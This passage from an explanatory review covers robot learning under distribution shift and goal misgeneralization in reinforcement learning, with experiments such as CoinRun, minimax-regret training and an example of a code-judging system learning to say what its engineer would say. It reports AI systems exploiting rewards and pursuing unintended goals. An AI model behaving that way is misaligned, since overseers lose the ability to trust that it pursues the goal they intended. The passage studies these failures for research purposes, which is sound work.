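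Adamkiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the way generators compress images could explain the result. They passed real photographs through the compression stage of three generators and trained on the output. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 73 to about 70 per cent, so compression explains only a small part of the result, although it removed much of the useful fine detail.

Detailed scene descriptions made the newer generators' pictures more varied and therefore better training examples, but hardly improved their textures. The researchers got these descriptions by captioning real training photographs, which requires having such photographs. The experiments used relatively small training sets and publicly available generators, so they do not rule out better results with other models or much more data.

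### Learned world models as simulators

A *world model* is a network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after a given action, often as video. A robot can practise inside these predictions as it would in an ordinary simulator, without anyone having to program the friction of each surface. Real data is still needed, because the world model learns from recorded robot movements. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) points out that the benefit depends on whether the model preserves the effects of the robot's actions.

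World models have already produced substantial gains on real robots. Policies trained with data from the world model in *BWM* (2026) succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 53 per cent for the best competing world model. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), two policies that had already learned from demonstrations practised in a world model that predicts touch as well as vision. Average success over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 70.8 per cent for the stronger policy and from 11.2 to 19.1 per cent for the weaker one. The weaker policy's success rate stayed at zero on two of the tasks, handling a test tube and a Rubik's cube.

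A world model can predict accurately and still be a poor place to learn. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a world model trained on six million steps from a conventional physics simulator. It predicted that simulator's behaviour more accurately than an earlier world model that had not been trained on the simulator's data. But an existing walking policy that could walk inside the earlier model could not walk inside the more accurate one, where it fell in 15.5 per cent of episodes and followed its commands only 31 per cent as well as in the physics simulator. Doubling the training time improved command-following to 49 per cent of the physics simulator's level but raised the share of episodes with falls to 26.6 per cent.

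A policy trained inside the more accurate world model learned to end each episode immediately, and the average episode shrank from 228 steps to one. The researchers had penalized steps on which the model's parallel predictions disagreed, to keep the policy away from situations the model predicted poorly, but this penalty outweighed any reward the policy could get by walking. The fault was therefore in the reward computed inside the model, which favoured ending the episode immediately.

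Developers also use world models to estimate how well a policy will work before trying it on a robot. The estimates in *BWM* had a correlation of 0.908 with results on real hardware. But a world model can predict the right number of failures for the wrong reasons. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduced policies' errors, the stage of the task at which policies fail, and the conditions that turn success into failure. It found substantial gaps.

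Recordings of successful work may contain too few failures for a world model to learn from, and simulators can supply more. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) further trained several world models on simulated experience and tested them on real recordings. For one model, this training improved the match between predicted and recorded images less on failed attempts (by 0.92 decibels) than on successful ones (by 1.34 decibels).

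## Expert demonstrations as examples for robots and vehicles

Robots and self-driving cars often learn by copying an expert. While a person drives a car or guides a robot arm, a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A network then learns to predict the actions from the readings. This method, *behaviour cloning*, is supervised learning with the expert's actions as labels, so nobody has to define a reward. But even a faultless expert's examples are unrepresentative, because the expert avoids the situations that the learner's mistakes will produce.

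### Recovery that no demonstration shows

Behaviour cloning chooses the policy

$$
\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{expert}}}\big[\ell(s, \pi)\big],
$$

where $d_{\text{expert}}$ is the distribution of states the expert visits and $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how far the policy departs from the expert's action in state $s$. Once the policy is in control, its own actions help determine which states come next. The learner therefore causes part of the domain shift itself.

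In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the controller's falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., their expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner often got stuck right against an obstacle, a position missing from the demonstrations.

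### Why errors can grow with the square of the time

Suppose a drive lasts $T$ steps and each bad step costs at most 1. On the expert's own states, the policy picks a wrong action at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t$, and the average of these probabilities is $\varepsilon$. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in states the expert would have visited, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the policy may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of at most $T$. Adding up over all the steps gives

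$$
\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t \, T \;=\; \varepsilon T^2 .
$$

To avoid this, Ross and colleagues have the expert label the states the learner itself reaches, a method they call *DAgger* (for "dataset aggregation"). The expert drives first, and a policy learns from the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The new examples are added to the old ones, a new policy learns from all of them, and the cycle repeats.

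Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Postponing the expert's takeover by one step adds cost only if the learner's action at that step is wrong, and then at most $u$. Postponing it step by step from the start of the drive to the end therefore adds at most $u\varepsilon T$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states.

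The kart's controller steered five times a second, so a minute's drive has 300 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound is $0.001 \times 300^2 = 90$ bad steps. If each mistake leads to at most five bad steps, the second is $5 \times 0.001 \times 300 = 1.5$. For a ten-minute drive, the bounds are 9,000, which is more than the drive's 3,000 steps, and 15. A cloned policy may do far better than these upper bounds, although Ross and colleagues cite problems on which the number of bad steps does grow with $T^2$.

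DAgger's guarantee requires an expert who can label the learner's states, a policy that can match those labels closely, and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally lack. If one mistake is irreversible, such as driving off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and DAgger's advantage disappears. The racing game put the kart back on the track after each fall, and after 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger's policy no longer fell off.

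Later theoretical results are somewhat more favourable to behaviour cloning. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that querying the expert cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, for a given number of demonstrations, the performance gap between the cloned policy and the expert grows at most in proportion to $T$ if the expert follows one fixed rule throughout, the learner can represent that rule, and training uses the logarithmic loss. Under these conditions, a longer demonstration also contains more evidence about the rule. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the gap can again grow with $T^2$.

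A policy that matched such an expert perfectly on every state the expert visits would never leave those states on its own. Its behavior elsewhere would matter only if something such as a gust of wind or an unfamiliar starting position put it there.

### The brake light

A small average error can still be disastrous if it falls on the wrong steps. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a hypothetical example to explain how a policy can come to depend on an effect of the expert's action instead of its cause. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on and drives badly, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians.

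Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames with ten stops of 20 frames each, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after the stop ends. It agrees with the driver on the other 980 frames, or 98 per cent. But when the rule controls the car, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes.

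More input can therefore make a policy worse by adding another target that fits the demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues tested this on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input, for instance as a number in the corner of the screen. The policies with this extra input had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out error and the score. In an earlier experiment with a realistic driving game, a policy that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

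A learner can easily come to rely on the previous action as a cue, because drivers usually continue what they are doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. The paper's method can work from recordings alone because the misleading cue is known in advance.

When nobody knows which cue is misleading, the experimenter has to break the link between cue and action. Switching the brake light on and off at random would show that it has no effect on when the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues search for causes in this way. Because $n$ inputs give $2^n$ possible sets of causes, they don't train a separate policy for each set. They train one network with random subsets of the inputs hidden and indicate which inputs remain, so that it learns a policy for every subset.

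They then look for the right subset in one of two ways. They either ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most, such as when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off, or let the policies act and compare their total rewards. Even thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, so the researchers estimate a score for each input instead of trying every subset.

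On the two control tasks, comparing rewards over tens of episodes brought performance close to that of a policy without the misleading input. Querying the expert also helped on these tasks and took far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on one of them to reach similar rewards. In the Atari games, only comparing rewards worked. The method needs inputs that separate the light from the pedestrian. It did worse on one task when the researchers blended the inputs, and they did not test it on realistic driving.

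Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, propose a method that needs neither expert queries nor rewards. It varies the system's starting state, and they prove that under certain assumptions it never masks an input that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control systems.

### When the scene gives away the instruction

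Many developers now train a single policy for many tasks. A *vision-language-action model* usually starts from a network pretrained on images and text, learns from robot demonstrations, and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. If each scene in the demonstrations comes with only one instruction, the policy can predict the action without using the instruction at all. *APT* (2026) expresses this as

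$$
L_{\text{both}} \;\le\; L_{\text{scene}} \;\le\; L_{\text{both}} + H(\text{instruction} \mid \text{scene}),
$$

where $L_{\text{both}}$ and $L_{\text{scene}}$ are the lowest achievable training losses with and without the instruction, and $H$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. With one instruction per scene, $H$ is zero and using the instruction brings no reduction in loss.

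Ordinary tests can hide the problem because they repeat the same pairings. In *LangForce* (2026), a model given only images succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model also given instructions.

Collecting more demonstrations does not necessarily break the pairing between tasks and the settings they were recorded in. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of over a million episodes, combines datasets that different groups recorded with their own cameras, rooms and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead performed "pick up the coke", a task from another part of the collection.

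For two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, Xing and colleagues measure the association between viewpoint and task by

$$
\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4},
$$

where $C$ is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task in each dataset, $C = 0$ and the association is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, $C = 8$ and the measure falls to a third. But the viewpoint still reveals which four tasks are possible. Only overlap between the datasets can remove that clue.

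They tested the value of overlap on a real robot arm. In the demonstrations, one camera position always appeared with one object and instruction, and a second position always appeared with a different object and instruction. They trained a pretrained policy, π0, on these demonstrations and then tested it on the tasks with the camera positions swapped.

| Training data | Success with swapped camera positions (%) |
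|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 20 |
| With artificial views from the other position | 55 |
| With a third object shown from both positions | 75 |

The demonstrations with the third object did not fill the empty cells, which would show the first two objects from the other camera position. A policy could still have fitted every demonstration by following the instruction for the third object and the viewpoint for the other two. In most attempts the policy didn't learn this rule, perhaps because it is more complicated than always following the instruction.

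Adding variety carelessly can make a model generalize worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in a simulated experiment from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

### Moving objects and changing requests

LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with only tiny changes to the objects' starting positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. Policies trained to pick up a bottle of salad dressing still closed the gripper where the bottle usually stood, even when it was gone. They also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

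*An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) compares six policies on this test, including its own, PatchWAM. All six learned from the original LIBERO demonstrations. The entries are success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Original tasks | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | 97.0 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 20.8 | 0.8 |
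| SimVLA | 98.5 | 98.8 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| PatchWAM | 98.4 | 96.8 | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| QuoVLA | 99.8 | 99.5 | 36.0 | 25.5 |

The high scores for reworded instructions are poor evidence that the policies understand them, since a policy that ignores the instruction would also score high. Changing the task distinguishes understanding the instruction from ignoring it, and most of the policies failed almost completely when the task changed.

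In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven conditions, including the camera's viewpoint and the robot arm's starting pose. The effects differed greatly between policies.

| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Background changed | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 80.0 | 34.3 |
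| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |

After a camera move, a policy may fail only because it misjudges where the right object is. Asking for a different object in the same scene is a more informative test. Success fell almost to zero in that test, and OpenVLA-OFT tended to carry out the original task. With a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed.

Training on varied demonstrations helped with some of these changes. Fei and colleagues added over 20,000 simulated demonstrations, which raised the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent over the whole test. Its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent after camera moves, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with new starting poses.

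By late 2026, policies trained without such variation were doing as well or better. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 98.2 per cent on the original tasks and 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus. The policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75 per cent on the original tasks and 80.03 per cent over all 10,030 variants. PatchWAM scored 80.2 per cent when trained on the original demonstrations and 91.8 per cent when trained on varied ones.

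Despite these gains, policies can still rely on remembered places. Trained on the original demonstrations, PatchWAM succeeded in 80.2 per cent of attempts on LIBERO-Plus but only 8.8 per cent on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects. The layout changes in LIBERO-Plus include adding objects and shifting the requested one. LIBERO-PRO swaps the positions of the requested object and another, so a policy that returns to the old place picks up the wrong object.

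### What sends the arm to the old place

An arm that returns to the old place could be responding to the familiar scene or going to a location it associates with the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these explanations in six policies by recording where the gripper first closed.

| What the policy follows | Requested object moved | Different object requested in the same scene |
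|---|---|---|
| The scene | Old place | Place of the scene's original task |
| A location tied to the instruction | Old place | Requested object's place in training |
| The object in the image | New place | Requested object's current place |

When the object moved, five of the six policies almost always went to its old place. When the request changed instead, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene, while π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

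Inside π0.5, the parts that process an object's name responded to the object's new position even when the arm went elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect movement, one through image processing and one directly to the part that produces actions. By a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy could locate the object and sometimes used that information, but the direct route often sent the arm back to the familiar place. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts.

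They used this finding to correct the policy without retraining it. At each stage of generating a movement, they compute

$$
\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_{\text{image}} - v_{\text{direct}},
$$

where $v$ is the policy's usual output, the other two terms are the changes that each route makes to it, and $a$ sets how much to strengthen the image route. On a larger set of attempts with moved objects, success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent, so the arm still failed more often than not.

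Other remedies change the training data or the inputs. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that collecting broader data is expensive, and that removing a misleading camera view also removes information that other tasks may need. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) instead changes the representation that the policy learns. Its method had the highest average success under LIBERO-Plus's visual changes among the compared policies with the same inputs.

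Rebalancing existing demonstrations is sometimes enough to improve a robot's performance. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In training, horizontal pulls were more common against a white background. When tested against white, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall. It succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts. The researchers found that demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white contributed most to these failures, and they rebalanced the training set. Success rose to 84 per cent, though every test used the white background.

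## Training environments in which two goals coincide

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns without demonstrations by trying actions, receiving a reward when it succeeds, and adjusting its policy to get more reward. It usually practises on many *levels*, versions of a task in which a program rearranges the walls, obstacles and starting positions. Even if the designers specify the reward correctly, so that the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin wherever it lies, the levels also act as examples of the goal. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, "go to the coin" and "go right" receive the same reward, and only a level with the coin elsewhere can distinguish them.

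### A wrong goal or a lost ability

An agent that earns nothing in such a level may have got stuck at the first obstacle, or it may have cleared every obstacle and run past the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralization only for the second case, in which the agent still acts capably in a changed environment but earns low reward, apparently because it is optimizing a different reward.

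To make "appears to optimize" precise, the researchers compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes:

$$
p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).
$$

The first is the probability of the path assuming the agent was heading for some goal $R$, averaged over the possible goals with weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$. The second is the probability of the path assuming the agent was a device $d$, which reacts to whatever is in front of it by fixed rules. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and the first probability is higher on average.

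Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, using paths built to illustrate each case.

| Path | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorized route | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

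The calculation is feasible on a grid with at most 400 possible goals but quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In the video-game experiments, the researchers instead inferred the goal from where the agents went. Shah and colleagues define the failure more broadly, for any learning system, and require that the system still have the abilities the intended goal requires.

Langosco and colleagues do not say how low "low reward" is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose two reference points. The first is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and an agent that falls below it does harm. The second, usually far lower, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. An agent's performance becomes more catastrophic as it falls from the first towards the second. An agent that runs past a coin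 does not fall below the first, because nobody would have collected the coin without the agent either.

### Coins, cheese, keys and a bad guide

The best-known experiments date from 2022. In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

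They also trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. When only 2 per cent of the levels, or about 2,000, were of this kind, the agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. The researchers also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Even the agent trained without any moved coins hit it somewhat more often than that, so the coin had some influence on where the agent went.

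"Go right" and "go to the wall" both explain a run to the end of the level. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it in all 114 runs that reached it, which points to "go right". (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* simplifies slightly when it describes the agent as going to the coin's original location.)

The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change them. The actor continued past the point that the critic rated highest, so even this simple agent had two components with different wrong targets.

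In one maze game, every training level had a piece of cheese in the top right corner. After training, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese was instead placed at varying positions in a region around the corner during training, performance improved as the region grew, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another version, the training goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and the test offered a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour instead of shape.

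An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the two goals diverge slightly in training. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because agents reach keys more often than they open chests.

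Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the correct order while an expert partner showed the way, so "visit the spheres in order" and "follow the partner" required the same movements. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, a worse result than having no agent at all. It did this even though, as Google DeepMind (2022) points out, it could observe that reward. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent lost ability and got stuck, but it did no worse than having no agent.

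The failure can also occur without reinforcement learning, and in agents that never stop training. Google DeepMind gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an algebraic expression, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to ask for. On expressions with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a redundant question. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that never stopped learning learned to chop down trees as fast as it could and nearly wiped them out. It learned to harvest sustainably once the trees had grown back, which would have been too late if they couldn't regrow.

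### Average reward and worst-case regret

A 2 per cent share of separating levels was enough in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller share except zero. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied whether a different training objective could compensate when separating levels are rarer (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025).

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward over the training levels. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training mazes and elsewhere in the other ten, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. One policy always goes to the corner. Another always heads for the cheese but fails to reach it 2 per cent of the time in every maze.

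| Policy | Average reward | Greatest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |
| Heads for the cheese, clumsily | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Average reward favours the policy with the wrong goal. *Regret* favours the clumsy one. A policy's regret in a level is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible there,

$$
G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),
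$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose greatest regret is smallest, $\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Real training only approximates the best policy, so they assume it can return any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score. Let $\alpha$ be the share of separating levels in training, and scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the rival goal loses at most 1 in each separating level and nothing in the others, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training for average reward can return this policy. If separating levels make up a share $\beta$ of deployment, and pursuing the rival goal can lose more than $C$ in each, the policy's average shortfall in deployment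 can exceed $\beta C$. The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it leaves out the inductive biases that determine which policy a network learns.

Minimax regret leaves no such room. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle do the best possible thing in every one, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any mixture of those levels that it meets in deployment. The frequency of separating levels in training drops out, because taking a maximum ignores how common each level is. (If the agent sees only part of a level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.)

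Maximizing the lowest reward would not work as well. In a maze where walls enclose the cheese, every policy earns zero, so training with this objective could concentrate on that maze, which teaches the agent nothing. Regret there is also zero, because no policy could have done better.

The designers need a program that can generate levels in which the two goals lead to different behavior, and a reward that is correct in those levels, but they do not need to know the rival goal in advance. The guarantee does not cover levels the program cannot generate.

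### How rare the separating levels could be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of separating levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried using none. Their standard method was domain randomization, which here means drawing every level from a fixed mixture.

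The regret-based methods add an "adversary", a program that stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The simpler of the two adversaries could store only levels that the generator had produced. The other, ACCEL, also made altered copies of stored levels, but in the main experiments an alteration could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

CoinRun's figure of 2 per cent does not hold in every environment. With domain randomization, agents trained on the cheese in the corner or on Keys and Chests pursued the wrong goal until levels that separate the two goals made up about 10 per cent of training. For the cheese on a dish, 1 per cent was enough. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and competently pursued the wrong goal in separating ones, so they had not lost their abilities.

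In the corner maze, every regret-based method led to the intended goal when 1 per cent of training levels separated the two goals. The best combination was ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, which worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The exact calculation used a program that solved each maze to find the best possible score, which few real tasks allow. The practical alternative subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the best score it has ever achieved there. If the agent has never done well in a level, this estimate is close to zero even when the true regret is large. In the separating levels of Keys and Chests, an agent has to find three chests among ten keys and rarely does well by luck. ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse there than domain randomization.

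The regret-based methods also failed when separating levels were too rare for the adversary to find and keep. When there were none, ACCEL could succeed only if its alterations created them. The theorem assumes that the adversary finds the worst levels, and in most of the failures it did not.

### Choices between objects that never appeared together

Each experiment so far set the intended goal against one rival that the researchers had chosen. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested a much wider range of rivals. They trained agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. If the maze contains no other object, an agent earns full reward whether its goal is "go to the red thing", "go to the cross" or "go to any object".

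Of the 298 agents, some trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Some training mazes also contained a second object that gave no reward. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The objects combined four colours with six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that had never marked a goal. Each agent attempted each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times.

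Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between objects. To see whether they did, Brown and Young used a rating system from chess, which gives each object $A$ a score $s_A$ and predicts

$$
P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.
$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For the 108 agents trained without a second object in the maze, the scores predicted the more frequent choice correctly in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of these agents had therefore learned a fairly stable target, even though nothing in training specified what it should be.

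Shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature, and black was the least. The earlier maze agent instead favoured colour when it chose a yellow gem over a red line, as did the classifiers that sorted coloured shapes by colour. Brown and Young attribute their result to the known tendencies of convolutional networks, the standard type for images. But the earlier maze agent was also convolutional, so the particular shapes and colours probably matter too.

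An agent's first goal continued to influence its choices after training on a second, even when the two goals shared no feature. When the goals shared a feature, such as the color red, that feature gained influence and the new feature gained less than it would have otherwise. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

### Latent policy gradients

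Brown and Young also predicted these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

First, the method describes each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature that the object has. The ten numbers $w$ represent what the agent has learned. The value of an object is then

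$$
v = \phi \cdot S w,
$$

where the *saliency matrix* $S$ determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. If the maze contains only this object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is $p = e^{v}/(1+e^{v})$. With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, reaching the second and reaching neither are in the ratio $e^{v_1} : e^{v_2} : 1$.

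Next, the method simulates training by adjusting $w$ in small steps to increase

$$
J = p + \tau h(p),
$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when $p$ is one half. The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets its strength. The two balance when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If the simulation runs until then, the result is

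$$
w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^{2}}\, S^{T}\phi .
$$

The formula divides the value that the goal still lacks (the numerator) among the goal's features. The simulation starts a second stage of training from the first stage's final numbers.

For example, let $1/\tau = 5$, and let $S$ give each shape a weight of 2 and each colour a weight of 1, with no feature affecting another. All values start at zero. The entries show how much each feature adds to an object's value.

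| Training history | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red ring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |

After the first stage on the red cross, a red ring is already worth 1, so the second stage adds only 4, of which red receives 0.8 and the ring 3.2. The cross keeps its value of 4. The model therefore predicts that this agent will choose a blue cross more often than a blue ring, although its latest goal was a ring. The example also reproduces the strengthening of the shared feature (red rises from 1 to 1.8), the weakening of the new one (the ring gets 3.2, where the cross got 4) and the effect of training order.

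Brown and Young set the weights by fitting 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents, to make the predicted choices match the observed ones. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the first stage did worse, but one that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model, so the order of the stages explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

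The study covers one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages and one random starting point per agent. The model assumes an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits objects built from a colour and a shape but may not suit goals such as honesty. It also has to learn the saliency matrix from the choices of similar agents, so a developer who wanted to predict a new system's goal would first have to test related systems on cases that separate the possible goals.

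### When no training level separates the goals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the extreme case, in which training contains no separating level at all. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two goals $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ if, under every distribution $\sigma$ used in training, the same policies are optimal for both:

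$$
\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for all training distributions } \sigma.
$$

In CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level, getting the coin and reaching the end nearly coincide as goals. The lemma for environments where two goals coincide adds two conditions. The rival goal must lead to very poor results on some other distribution, and the training method must have no preference among agents that do equally well in training. The method may then return an agent that competently pursues the rival goal in new situations.

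The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it rules out some tempting remedies. More examples of the same kind, longer training and a more accurate reward will not help, because the optimal policies are already the same for both goals. Developers must either add a distribution on which the optimal policies differ, or choose between equally successful agents on some other basis. The lemma does not establish how likely the wrong goal is, which depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training method. Domain randomization failed in the corner maze even when 1 per cent of the levels separated the two goals, so a little unambiguous data is not always enough.

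The rival goal can also be to imitate the people who give the feedback. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the labels fit both "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say". The two goals differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, imitating the engineer fits the labels better than judging the code correctly.

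### Whether "misgeneralization" names one failure

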